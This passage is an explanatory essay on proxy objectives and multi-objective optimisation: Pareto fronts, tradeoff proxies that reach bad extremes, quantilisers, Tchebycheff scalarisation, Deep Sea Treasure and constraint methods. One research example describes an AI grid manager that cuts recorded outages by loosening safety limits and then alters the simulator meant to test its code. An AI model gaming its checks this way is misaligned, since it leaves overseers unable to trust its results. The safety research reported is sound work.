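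The other half starts from any Pareto-optimal point s*. With two attributes, no other feasible point lies above it, to its right, or both. This leaves a gap between the feasible set and the quadrant above and to the right of s*. Cross and colleagues draw a curve through s* that slopes downward everywhere and stays inside the gap, so that it touches the feasible set only at s*. They define V(s) as the amount by which every attribute of s would have to fall for s to land on the curve. V is zero on the curve and negative below it, so s* is the only feasible point with the highest score. Every optimiser therefore concentrates its probability around s*, and the expected value to people approaches U(s*).

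The curve can bend to fit the gap, so the feasible set doesn't have to be convex. On the menu at the start, no weighted sum picks option B at (4, 4). But the proxy

V = the smaller score + 0.1 × the sum of the scores

gives B a score of 4.8, D 3.6, and A and C only 1 each. So an optimiser with this proxy picks B.

A proxy that isn't a weighted sum can also reach extremes of the Pareto front that positive weights never quite reach. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can serve more meals by buying cheaper ingredients. Every point on the curved front is best for some tradeoff proxy, including the end where the AI sacrifices satisfaction completely.

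If we use the quarter disc for this trade-off, with x for meals and y for satisfaction, one proxy that leads to the corner (1, 0) is

V = x + y³/2

More of either attribute always raises the score, but the first units of satisfaction raise it very little. Increasing y from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.0005 to the score, while the resulting loss of meals lowers the score by ten times as much. The corner with no satisfaction scores 1, and every other point on the arc scores less. So an AI can value satisfaction, in the sense that it always prefers more to less with meals held fixed, and still provide none.

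### Disappointing or disastrous?

The theorem also bounds the damage. A tradeoff proxy leads to the Pareto front, so in the limit of perfect optimisation people get at least the value of the worst point on it. If they value 2a + b on the quarter disc, that point is (0, 1), which is worth 45 per cent as much as the best point. That would be disappointing, but "catastrophic" seems too strong a word for it.

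The worst point can be far worse if people need some of everything. Suppose they value the smaller of a and b, plus 0.01 × (a + b). This value still rises with each attribute, but each corner is worth only about 1.4 per cent as much as the best point, even though the feasible options and the front are the same as before.

In some feasible sets, a tradeoff proxy can even lead to the worst feasible point. Cross and colleagues show that this is possible only when some point neither dominates any other feasible point nor is dominated by one. They illustrate it with a rhombus. For example, in the rhombus with vertices (0, 10), (6, 6), (10, 0) and (4, 4), if people value a point (a, b) at a + 3b but the proxy scores it at 3a + b, the proxy is highest at (10, 0), the point people value least.

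| Vertex | Value to people | Score under the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 30 | 10 |
| (6, 6) | 24 | 24 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 30 |

The optimiser chooses (10, 0), the feasible point worth least to people. Even (4, 4), which (6, 6) dominates, would have been better for them.

Cross and colleagues consider such sets possible but not very natural. If the optimiser could also waste resources and reach (0, 0), (10, 0) would no longer be the worst point, because it dominates (0, 0). They consider sets at the other extreme, where no tradeoff proxy does any harm, equally unnatural. An example is a square whose top right corner dominates every other point.

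### How likely is a bad proxy?

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their result is that it shows bad proxies exist without showing that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that chance would require a probability for each proxy that training might produce.

The risk of a bad result depends on the shape of the front. Suppose people value 2a + b, and the optimiser's weight on a is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with the rest on b. On the straight front a + b = 1, half of the weights leave people with 50 per cent of the best possible value. On the quarter disc, about 6 per cent of the weights leave them with half or less. A proxy like x + y³/2 isn't a weighted sum, so this calculation assigns it zero probability.

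Cross and colleagues point out that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. They note that if we make the natural assumption that training favours simple functions, the choice of language can make the probability of any given proxy as large or small as we like. A useful estimate of that probability would need to reflect the biases of a real training method.

*But exactly how complex and fragile*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason for optimism. Someone who writes down human values by hand might forget consciousness altogether, much as someone describing a face might forget the nostrils. A modern machine-learning system's impression of a face is imperfect, but it usually looks very like a face. Learned values might similarly be slightly wrong and still preserve most of what people care about. This is a guess about the kinds of error that training produces.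 If it is right, the errors in trade-off rates might also be mild.

A proxy that is close to people's values in every state would be enough to prevent a terrible result. If the proxy is always within ε of U, the state that maximises it is at most 2ε worse for people than the best one, since the proxy can overrate the chosen state by at most ε and underrate the best by at most ε. Testing a sample of states can't establish that a proxy is this close everywhere. Cross and colleagues proved that when states vary continuously, a proxy can agree closely with people on any share of them short of 100% and still lead to the worst state, because its scores can have a very narrow spike there.

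They also give an example with only four states, in which two trains are approaching a junction and an AI controls two switches. The proxy matches people's values for three of the four settings, but it gives its highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash. Cross's *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the research, accepts that requiring the proxy to be close to people's values everywhere would exclude the worst proxies, but argues that nobody could feasibly guarantee this closeness because changing a tiny part of the function can destroy it.

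### How much would the designers have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse the likelihood of catastrophe in terms of information, for rewards that depend only on outcomes. They compare two agents. The first knows nothing about its environment or its designers' goals and usually achieves little. For example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there. The second is a superintelligent robot that knows its environment and maximises an arbitrary reward, which could lead it to rearrange the whole world to no purpose. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between these two outcomes.

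They then work out how much information about the designers' goals a proxy needs if a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold T. Let ε be the average true reward from maximising the best arbitrary proxy, plus half a standard deviation. Let p be the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The number of bits is at least

(1/p) × [T log₂(T/ε) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − ε))]

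The expression in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is there because the designers can't know in advance which safe outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to cover many of them.

With a threshold of 0.5 and ε equal to 0.001, the term in square brackets is about 4 bits. If no outcome can be achieved more than one time in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome could take terabytes, and that the designers would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts only the bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which is far fewer than a full description needs if safe outcomes are reasonably common.

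The bound also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent learns nothing about other outcomes from finding that one is good. Marklund and colleagues extend the bound to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, but argue that this extension may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same circumstances. A reliable list of objectives would violate the independence assumption more thoroughly. If people's values were a weighted sum of ten measurable scores, ten weights would determine the value of every outcome. The hard part would be finding ten scores that stayed accurate in situations nobody had seen. In another of Marklund and colleagues' examples, an AI that manages an electricity grid reduces recorded outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator meant to test its code.

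### Searching less hard

All these results concern very strong optimisation. A flawed proxy can still be useful if the optimiser stops early. Suppose people value 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and the feasible set is a + b ≤ 1. Starting from (0.4, 0.4), the optimiser first moves in the direction that improves the proxy fastest. It reaches the front at about (0.47, 0.53), and the value to people rises from 1.2 to 1.47. It then moves along the front to (0, 1), and the value falls to 1, below its starting level. Moving towards the front improved both attributes, so the error in the weights did little harm. Once on the front, the optimiser could improve one attribute only by reducing the other, and the wrong weights led it to give up a, which people value more, to gain b.

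Marklund and colleagues prove a result of this kind, called *Goldilocks' Law*. They limit the agent by penalising it for moving away from a safe starting distribution over policies, which amounts to using the Boltzmann optimiser with a moderate k. However little information the designers can provide, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will give them a better result than the safe starting point. This requires only that, among starting policies that look equally good, some sometimes turn out better than others. But the result doesn't identify the right proxy, the right amount of optimisation or the size of the gain.

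Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. People would need to know only whether true value was rising or falling, not how to calculate it. Even this can be hard to tell, because harm may take time to appear or have some other cause. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a more ambitious method. At each step, people identify the attribute that adds the most value per extra unit of resources and the one that adds the least, and the optimiser trades only between those two. Under their assumptions, this leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that it requires people to measure every attribute and its contribution to true value, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

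A *quantiliser* limits the search in a different way. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 10 per cent when q = 0.1.

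This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if the actions do hidden harm, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent copied the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. If one in a million of the things people might do would cause a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has at most a one in 100,000 chance of causing it. A maximiser would cause it every time if the proxy scored that action highest. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

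Picking at random from a top fraction of the options makes the search weaker. If scores are normally distributed, the best of a million options is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. A random pick from the top 1 per cent averages only 2.7 standard deviations above it, and one from the top 10 per cent averages 1.8. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a post on LessWrong, describes the fraction as something people can adjust to suit their tolerance for risk.

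The guarantee is useful only if actions drawn from the base distribution are rarely harmful. *When to use quantilization*, also on LessWrong, bases this assumption on the idea that people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

When a proxy has the wrong trade-off rates, a quantiliser's results depend heavily on its base distribution. Suppose people value 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and the base distribution is spread evenly along the line a + b = 1. Sampling from it would give people 1.5 on average. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks a point where b is between 0.9 and 1, which gives them 1.05 on average, hardly better than the 1 they get from a maximiser, which picks b = 1. Now suppose the proxy is the same but the base distribution comes from experienced managers, who always keep b between 0.2 and 0.4. Because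 the managers never go above 0.4, the quantiliser keeps b between 0.38 and 0.4, and people get about 1.61, close to the managers' average of 1.7.

Quantilisers also do poorly when they make many decisions in a row, as MIRI acknowledges. If an agent picks an action separately from the top 10 per cent at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as in the base distribution. A plan that no person would ever follow by chance could become quite likely, even though each step looked fairly ordinary.

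## What changes when the Pareto front is not convex?

On a front that is not convex, some compromises are not the best option under any weighted sum. An optimiser that uses weighted sums then jumps between more lopsided options, so for this method a non-convex front makes the results more extreme. The menu from earlier is a simple case:

A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4), C = (0, 10)

With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, B scores 4, while the better of A and C always scores at least 5, so the optimiser never chooses B. As w rises from 0 to 1, it chooses C until w reaches 0.5 and A after that. B is *unsupported*, meaning it is Pareto-optimal but not the best under any weighted sum. Every Pareto-optimal point on a convex front is *supported*, meaning it is the best under at least one weighted sum.

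B would need higher scores for any weights to select it. At (6, 6), it would be the best option for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. At (5, 5), it would tie with A and C when w is 0.5 and lose at every other weight. So when A and C are the alternatives, a weighted sum can select an even compromise only if the compromise gets at least half of the best score on each objective. With more objectives, a compromise can score lower and still win. Suppose there were ten objectives, and for each one there was an option that scored 10 on it and 0 on the rest. With a weight of 0.1 on each objective, each of those options would have a weighted sum of 1, so a compromise that scored 2 on every objective would win.

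### Gaps in the front

Increasing returns can produce a front of this kind. Suppose an optimiser divides one unit of a resource between two objectives, and each score is the square of the amount allocated, so each increment adds more than the last. The front is then the p = 1/2 curve from the earlier family, which bends towards the origin. An even split scores only (0.25, 0.25).

The calculation that found the best point on a rounded front now finds the worst one. With w = 0.6, that point is (0.16, 0.36), where the weighted sum is 0.24, compared with 0.4 at (0, 1) and 0.6 at (1, 0). An optimiser that improves its choice by small steps along the front will move away from this point, towards the end on the side where it started. So a weak search on this front also ends at a corner, but sometimes the lower-scoring one. For example, a search that starts at (0.09, 0.49) would finish at (0, 1),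 although (1, 0) scores higher.

Not every dip in a front leads to a corner. Consider a menu of five options:

(0, 10), (4, 9), (6, 5), (9, 4), (10, 0)

All five are Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum selects (6, 5), because (4, 9) and (9, 4) average (6.5, 6.5), which is higher on both objectives. With equal weights those two options tie for first, and both are compromises. A weighted sum can select only the options that a string stretched tightly around the outside of the front would touch. As the weights change, the selection jumps from one side of each gap to the other. How extreme the result is depends on where the gap ends. In the menu of A, B and C, the gap covers the whole front.

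Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explained these gaps geometrically. They also explained why evenly spread weights give unevenly spaced points even on a convex front. Each set of weights gives a point where the slope of the front matches the weights, so a small range of weights covers a long stretch wherever the slope hardly changes, as on the nearly straight front with p = 1.1.

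Trying more weights can fill the gaps between unevenly spaced points on a curved front, but no number of weights will reach an unsupported point.

### A submarine and ten treasures

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) credits Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues with showing, in *On the Limitations of Scalarisation for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Pareto Fronts* (2008), that learners using weighted sums cannot find solutions where a front bends inward. Vamplew's group also designed the standard test for this problem, a small game called Deep Sea Treasure.

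A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one square at a time. Each step lowers its score on the time objective by one point, and the game ends when it reaches a treasure. The more valuable treasures are farther away. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the original treasure values. With those values, the shortest routes give ten Pareto-optimal results.

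| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |

A weighted sum amounts to setting a price c for each step, in units of treasure, and maximising

treasure − c × steps

If c is the penalty per step, the nearest treasure scores 1 − c and the farthest scores 124 − 19c. These scores are equal when c is 123/18, or about 6.8. The submarine should go for the farthest treasure when c is below that value and the nearest when c is above it. None of the other eight treasures is the best choice at any value of c. Even when c is 6.8, the treasure worth 50 scores about −45, while the nearest and farthest both score between −5 and −6.

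Experiments match the calculation. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained a learner with 11 weightings, in steps of 0.1, and repeated the experiment ten times. The weighted sum ended up with only the nearest and farthest treasures. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated options instead of combining the scores, found nine of the ten treasures. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), one of the methods it was compared with also found only the two ends of the front, while the paper's own method found the entire front.

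*Hypervolume*, the usual measure of success in this field, can be high even when a method finds no compromise between the objectives. It is the area of all the score combinations that the solutions dominate, down to a fixed reference point. In Shah and Jeewa's experiment, the weighted sum found only two of the true front's ten points, neither of them a compromise, but achieved 97 per cent of the front's hypervolume. An engineer who checked only this figure might think the method had nearly succeeded.

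Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, point out that a table of about 240 entries is enough to solve Deep Sea Treasure, because the submarine can reach only 60 squares and has four moves. They consider the problem basic and not always representative of practical ones. The result also depends on the values of the treasures. Some researchers use a convex version with the same rules and routes, in which the nearest treasure is worth 0.7 and the farthest 23.7. Each extra step then adds 3.75 units of treasure at first and only 0.65 at the end. Maximising a weighted sum can now lead to a compromise. With a penalty of 1.2 per step, for example, the best option is the treasure worth 14.0, seven steps away.

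### Minimising the largest shortfall

Other ways of combining the scores do select B. The *Tchebycheff rule*, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, starts from an ideal point z that has the best attainable score on every objective. It then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal is smallest:

minimise T(y) = the largest of w₁(z₁ − y₁), …, wₘ(zₘ − yₘ)

On the menu, the ideal point is (10, 10). With both weights equal to 1, the results are

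| Option | Shortfalls | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 0) | 0 and 10 | 10 |
| B = (4, 4) | 6 and 6 | 6 |
| C = (0, 10) | 10 and 0 | 10 |

so the rule picks B. It continues to pick B until one weight is more than five thirds of the other.

This is the rule that Qiu and colleagues preferred for its control over straight fronts. It can also select any Pareto-optimal point p, whatever the shape of the front. To see why, place the ideal point slightly above the best score on each objective, so that all the shortfalls of p are positive, and give each objective the weight

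wᵢ = 1/(zᵢ − pᵢ)

Each weighted shortfall of p is then exactly 1. Another point does as well only if all its weighted shortfalls are at most 1, which means it scores at least as high as p on every objective. Since no feasible point dominates p, the other point must have the same scores as p.

The proof also applies to a corner. If the ideal is (11, 11) and p is A, the weights are 1 and 1/11. The largest weighted shortfall is then 1 for A, 7 for B and 11 for C, so the rule picks A. The Tchebycheff rule can pick a compromise on a non-convex front, but whether it does depends on the weights.

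An optimiser can reach B while still maximising a single number. B has the highest −T, the highest Nash product, and the highest value of the earlier proxy that added a tenth of the total to the smaller score. These scores are non-linear, but each is still one number that ranks all the options. A non-convex front therefore doesn't stop an AI from being a maximiser. An explicit constraint, such as a minimum of 3 on each objective, would also leave B as the only option.

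Stronger search can make the rule choose a corner unless someone rescales the scores. Suppose the optimiser finds a fourth option, E = (40, 0). The ideal point moves to (40, 10), so B now falls short by 36 on the first objective, while E falls short by only 10, on the second. With equal weights, the rule now picks E, which is a corner. If we divide each shortfall by the best score on that objective, B's largest shortfall is 0.9 and every other option's is 1, so the rule still picks B. It would do so even if E's first score were a million.

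#### Learning with a non-linear score

The Tchebycheff rule is harder to use when a system learns by trial and error. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé introduced it to reinforcement learning in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and compared it with weighted sums on Deep Sea Treasure. The average hypervolume was 762 with weighted sums and 938 with the Tchebycheff rule. Measured from their reference point, the whole front has a hypervolume of 1,155, and its two ends alone have exactly 762. The Tchebycheff learner therefore found some compromises, but gained less than half of the hypervolume that the weighted sum had missed.

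In Shah and Jeewa's experiment, the Tchebycheff rule kept only three of the ten treasures: the two at the ends of the front and a third that varied from run to run. The learner often found other treasures during training but lost them later. On a second problem, with three objectives and an unknown front, the weighted sum did better than the Tchebycheff rule, with a hypervolume of 71 against 49.

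One reason for the difficulty is that the learners in these experiments choose each action from estimates of future rewards alone. This works for a weighted sum, because the rewards already collected add the same amount to every option. But to minimise the largest shortfall from an ideal point, a learner must also count what it has already collected. Suppose the ideal is (10, 10), the learner has collected (6, 0), and it can now add either (2, 2) or (0, 5). The totals would be (8, 2) and (6, 5), with largest shortfalls of 8 and 5, so it should choose the second option. If it compares only the future rewards, the largest shortfalls are 8 and 10, and it chooses the first.

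The remedy is to let the system take account of the reward it has collected so far. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) does this on Deep Sea Treasure by giving the algorithm's neural network the accumulated reward as an input. When the network is trained under the Tchebycheff rule with different weights, it can learn policies in the part of the front that bends inward.

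#### The smooth version

Another difficulty is that the largest shortfall changes abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst one, which causes trouble for algorithms that improve a system in small steps. The *smooth* Tchebycheff rule replaces the largest shortfall with

μ × log(e^(w₁(z₁ − y₁)/μ) + … + e^(wₘ(zₘ − yₘ)/μ))

where μ is a positive number that controls the amount of smoothing. When μ is small, the largest shortfall dominates the sum and the rule behaves almost like the original. When μ is very large, the rule behaves almost like a weighted sum. On the menu with equal weights of 1, a μ of 1 gives B about 6.7 and the corners about 10, so B wins because lower is better. At a μ of 20, B has 19.9 and the corners have 19.5, so B loses. The switch comes at a μ of about 12.

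Qiu and colleagues show that the smooth version is also better at excluding dominated options. The original rule uses only the largest shortfall, so an option can tie with another that dominates it. The smooth version counts every shortfall, which breaks the tie in favour of the dominating option.

### Tossing a coin between corners

Lotteries are another way to remove the gaps in a front. A fair coin toss between A and C averages (5, 5), which dominates B, so B is no longer Pareto-optimal if we judge options by their averages. Each toss still ends at a corner, however. The averages that lotteries can achieve always form a convex set, because a random choice between two lotteries is itself a lottery, so the theorem for convex fronts applies to these averages.

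The difference between average and actual outcomes can matter a great deal. Suppose the submarine in Deep Sea Treasure goes for the farthest treasure with probability 13/18 and otherwise takes the nearest. On average, it uses 14 steps and collects about 90 units of treasure. The single treasure that is 14 steps away is worth 50 units, so randomising is far better on average. But if the submarine has only enough fuel for 14 steps, it runs out on 72 per cent of its trips and brings back 1 unit on the others.

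Whether the lottery counts as an improvement depends on when we apply the score. Let u be the score that combines the objectives, and let E stand for the average over the possible outcomes. The two possibilities are

score of the average outcome = u(E[y])

average of the outcomes' scores = E[u(y)]

Researchers call the first *scalarised expected return* and the second *expected scalarised return*, according to Cassimon and colleagues. The table compares the coin toss with B under both.

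| Way of combining the objectives | Coin toss, scoring the average | Coin toss, averaging the scores | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights of 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Smaller of the two scores | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Largest shortfall (lower is better) | 5 | 10 | 6 |

With a weighted sum, scoring the average outcome always gives the same result as averaging the scores, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. With the other two rules, the coin toss beats B if we score the average outcome but loses to B if we average the scores.

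If the optimiser scores each outcome and then averages the scores, no lottery can beat the best single option, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. So if a non-linear score ranks a compromise above the corners, it also ranks that compromise above any lottery between them. If the optimiser instead averages the outcomes and then scores the result, it may choose a lottery between two corners, even though its score was designed to favour balance.

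Cassimon and colleagues illustrate the choice with two applications. A traffic light policy operates many times, so its average performance matters most. A search for a neural network design may run only once, so its users care about the design they get from that run.

Repetition helps only if gains in one round can make up for losses in another. Suppose someone faces the menu 100 times and can store whatever they receive. Choosing B every time gives 400 of each good. Tossing a coin between A and C every time gives about 500 of each, and the chance that either total falls below 400 is about 3.5 per cent. Alternating between A and C gives exactly 500 of each. But if the second good is drinking water and it cannot be stored, the first round without any could be fatal.

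### Randomised and deterministic policies

The same distinction applies to systems that make many decisions in sequence. A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a *randomised* policy may choose its action at random. The averages that randomised policies can achieve form the convex polytope described earlier, and each of its vertices corresponds to a deterministic policy.

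For long-run averages, Luo and Pappas worked out how much randomness a non-linear score requires. If the score improves whenever any one of K objectives improves, as it does under the smooth Tchebycheff rule with positive weights, a best policy can be a mixture of at most K deterministic policies. With two objectives, two policies are enough, however many situations the system faces.

The proof has two steps. First, a best policy must be Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would score better. It therefore lies on one of the polytope's flat faces. Second, these faces have at most K − 1 dimensions, and any point on a d-dimensional face is a mixture of at most d + 1 of its vertices. For example, a point on a line segment is a mixture of the two ends, and a point in a triangle is a mixture of the three corners.

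Luo and Pappas add that two deterministic policies at neighbouring vertices differ in only one situation. The system therefore has to randomise only in that situation to reach a point on the edge between them.

In this setting, randomising can produce a compromise within a single run as well as in expectation. The system keeps returning to the situation where the two policies differ and makes a new random choice each time, so over a long run the actual averages approach the expected ones. If the system instead tosses a coin once, at the start, and follows the chosen policy for ever, the expected averages can be the same, but the system stays at one vertex. If the two vertices were A and C, one objective would get nothing for the whole run. A score that depends only on expected averages is the same for both procedures, so designers who want a compromise in each run have to specify that the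 randomness be spread over time.

Designers may not want any randomness. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that a randomised policy may be hard to explain in healthcare, where a patient could receive different treatments for the same condition on different visits. According to *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deterministic policies are preferable in deployed systems because randomised ones are unpredictable and make quality assurance harder.

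If the system has to use a deterministic policy, the front has gaps again. With a single situation and the actions A, B and C, the only achievable points are those of the three actions, and a weighted sum again misses B. The Tchebycheff rule can still identify every Pareto-optimal deterministic policy in principle. But Qiu and colleagues developed learning algorithms for it that work only with randomised policies, and left the deterministic case as an open question.

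Removing the randomness after training can also change the balance between objectives. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient* trains randomised policies, then switches to always taking the most probable action if the actions are discrete. A policy that chose A 51 per cent of the time and C 49 per cent would average (5.1, 4.9), a compromise that dominates B. After the switch, it would always choose A and get (10, 0). The paper's policies become less random during training, which should make such large changes less likely.

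The gaps tend to matter less when the system faces many situations. If ten situations are equally common and the system can choose A or C in each, a deterministic policy can choose A in five and C in the other five. This gives an average of (5, 5) without flipping a coin. The gaps matter more when one decision settles most of the outcome, because no other decisions can balance it.

### Tests on strongly non-convex fronts

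Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the ordinary and smooth Tchebycheff rules on a harder set of problems in *GraphAllocBench*, a benchmark in which a system acts as a city planner and divides resources such as water, food and labour among competing demands. The system should produce a suitable allocation for each set of preferences it receives, without retraining. They tried these two rules and one other alternative because they considered weighted sums ineffective on non-convex fronts. They found that the smooth Tchebycheff rule performed best on strongly non-convex fronts, though they did not give separate figures for each rule.

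They did compare their full system, which uses the smooth rule, with three other learning systems. The table shows the average hypervolume on a problem with a convex front and on two problems with broken, non-convex fronts. A value of 1 would mean that a system matched the ideal front.

| System | Convex front, 2 objectives | Non-convex front, 2 objectives | Non-convex front, 5 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
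| Jiang and colleagues' system | 1.000 | 0.282 | 0.295 |
| Pareto Set Learning | 0.990 | 0.211 | 0.197 |
| PD-MORL | 0.973 | 0.136 | 0.013 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 0.889 | 0.065 | 0.112 |

The system with the smooth rule did best on both non-convex problems, but it still achieved less than a third of the ideal hypervolume. Its lead is also uncertain, because each average comes from five runs, and on the two-objective problem its standard deviation was 0.213, much larger than its lead over the runner-up. The four systems use different learning algorithms, so the rule for combining objectives may not explain the differences between them. Across the whole benchmark, Pareto Set Learning had a higher hypervolume than Jiang and colleagues' system on 11 of 16 problems.

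The shape of the front was not the only difficulty. Jiang and colleagues explain that some objectives give no reward until the system has produced a minimum amount, for example when producing P units earns

the larger of 0 and P − 5

A system that is unsure how to divide its resources may put some into an objective that scores nothing below a threshold, but not enough to reach that threshold. On the two-objective non-convex problem, many of the solutions scored zero on one objective, although only one solution with that score could be Pareto-optimal. The others had wasted resources on that objective without raising its score.

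A threshold like this also makes a weighted sum choose a corner however many resources there are. Suppose two objectives each have the threshold of 5 and the system can produce 20 units in total. An even split scores (5, 5), while putting everything into one objective scores 15 on that objective and 0 on the other. With equal weights, the corner totals 15 and the even split totals 10. With 1,000 units, the totals are 995 and 990, because serving the second objective always uses up 5 units on its threshold. The Tchebycheff rule with equal weights chooses the even split in both cases. With only 10 units, the even split scores (0, 0), and no rule can find a compromise because no split gives both objectives a positive score.

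## Do explicit constraints keep the choice away from extremes?

An explicit constraint can rule out a corner directly by setting a floor for an objective. A strong optimiser will then usually leave that objective exactly at its floor, even when it could go much higher.

In the *constraint method*, the optimiser maximises one objective and keeps each of the others at or above a floor:

maximise y₁, subject to yᵢ ≥ fᵢ for i = 2, …, m

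For example, the reservoir's operators might maximise power while giving the farms at least 3 units of water. On the straight front from (10, 0) to (0, 10), they would choose (7, 3). No weighted sum has that point as its only optimum, because equal weights make every point on the line tie and unequal weights favour an endpoint.

With the right floors, the method can select any Pareto-optimal point p on a front of any shape. Suppose we set each floor at p's score on that objective. Any point that met every floor and did better on the first objective would dominate p, so no such point exists. Emmerich and Deutz point out that other floors can lead to dominated options. For example, A = (10, 0) and A′ = (10, 1) both meet a floor of 0 on the second objective and tie on the first, so the optimiser needs a tie-break to reject A, which A′ dominates.

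### From floors to weights

Suppose the optimiser maximises x on the quarter disc, with y required to be at least 0.3. The best point is on the arc at y = 0.3, where x is √(1 − 0.09), or about 0.954.

To find weights that pick the same point, we add the constraint to the score. The result is the *Lagrangian*

L(x, y) = x + λ(y − f)

where f is the floor and the multiplier λ is at least zero. Since λf is a constant, maximising L is the same as maximising a weighted sum with weights of 1 and λ. Any point that meets the floor has y − f ≥ 0, so its L is at least as high as its x. The highest L in the whole feasible set is therefore never below the best x that the floor allows, whatever λ is.

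On a convex front, maximising the weighted sum with some λ gives the same point as imposing the floor. If the floor changes the choice, the best point p that meets it has y = f. Leaving ties aside, p is Pareto-optimal, so by the theorem on convex fronts it is the best point under some weights w₁ and w₂. Dividing both by w₁ gives weights of 1 and λ = w₂/w₁. This works unless w₁ is zero, which can happen only if no feasible point is above the floor.

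With weights of 1 and λ, the best point on the arc has y/x = λ. The point (0.954, 0.3) is therefore best when λ is 0.3/0.954, or about 0.314, so these weights give the same result as the floor.

Economists call λ the *shadow price* of the constraint. For small increases in the floor, it is the amount of the main objective lost per unit of increase. For example, raising the floor from 0.30 to 0.31 lowers x by about 0.003.

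| Floor on y | Best x | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.436 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 7.0 |

On a rounded front, a low floor on y reduces x, the main objective, very little. A floor of 0.1 keeps y above its lowest value and reduces x by only half a per cent. But x has no floor of its own, and a floor of 0.99 on y leaves x at 14 per cent of its best value.

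The equivalence fails when the front isn't convex. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example with two penalties. The achievable pairs lie on the same arc from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the front is no longer convex because lower scores are now better. If the engineers cap the second penalty at 0.3, the best point is again (0.954, 0.3). A weighted sum never picks that point. When the weight on the second penalty is below 1, it picks (0, 1), which breaks the cap. When the weight is above 1, it picks (1, 0), which reduces the second penalty far below the cap and makes the first as large as possible.

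Even on a convex front, engineers rarely know the shadow price in advance. They can instead adjust λ during training, raising it while the system is below the floor and lowering it while the system is above. Ramirez and colleagues compared this with fixed weights on a task where a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or less, and the other six raised it to 75 per cent or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for adjusting λ, 15 reached the target. Accuracy was then 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed weight that brought the average closest to 70. They note that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

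### What happens to a floor when the options grow

The floor and the weights no longer give the same point once the feasible set changes. If the disc's radius grows from 1 to 10, weights of 1 and 0.314 give (9.54, 3), because the weighted sum keeps the same direction from the centre. The floor still gives y = 0.3, with x at about 9.996, but that y is now 3 per cent of its best feasible value, down from 30 per cent.

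The shadow price has also fallen, to 0.03. Raising y from 0.3 to 1 would now reduce x by less than 0.05 units, but the optimiser leaves y at 0.3 because any y above the floor adds nothing to what it maximises. A floor guarantees a minimum amount of y but not a minimum share. Whether that is enough depends on what the objective measures, as it did for the village that needed 3 units of grain.

The floor does better when only the other objective becomes easier to achieve. On the earlier quarter ellipse, where the highest feasible y was 10, equal weights gave a y of 0.1 when the highest feasible x was 1,000. With a floor of 3 on y, the optimiser chooses about (954, 3). The shadow price rises from 0.31 to 31 as the highest feasible x goes from 10 to 1,000, but y stays at 3 because the constraint rules out lower values however much x would gain.

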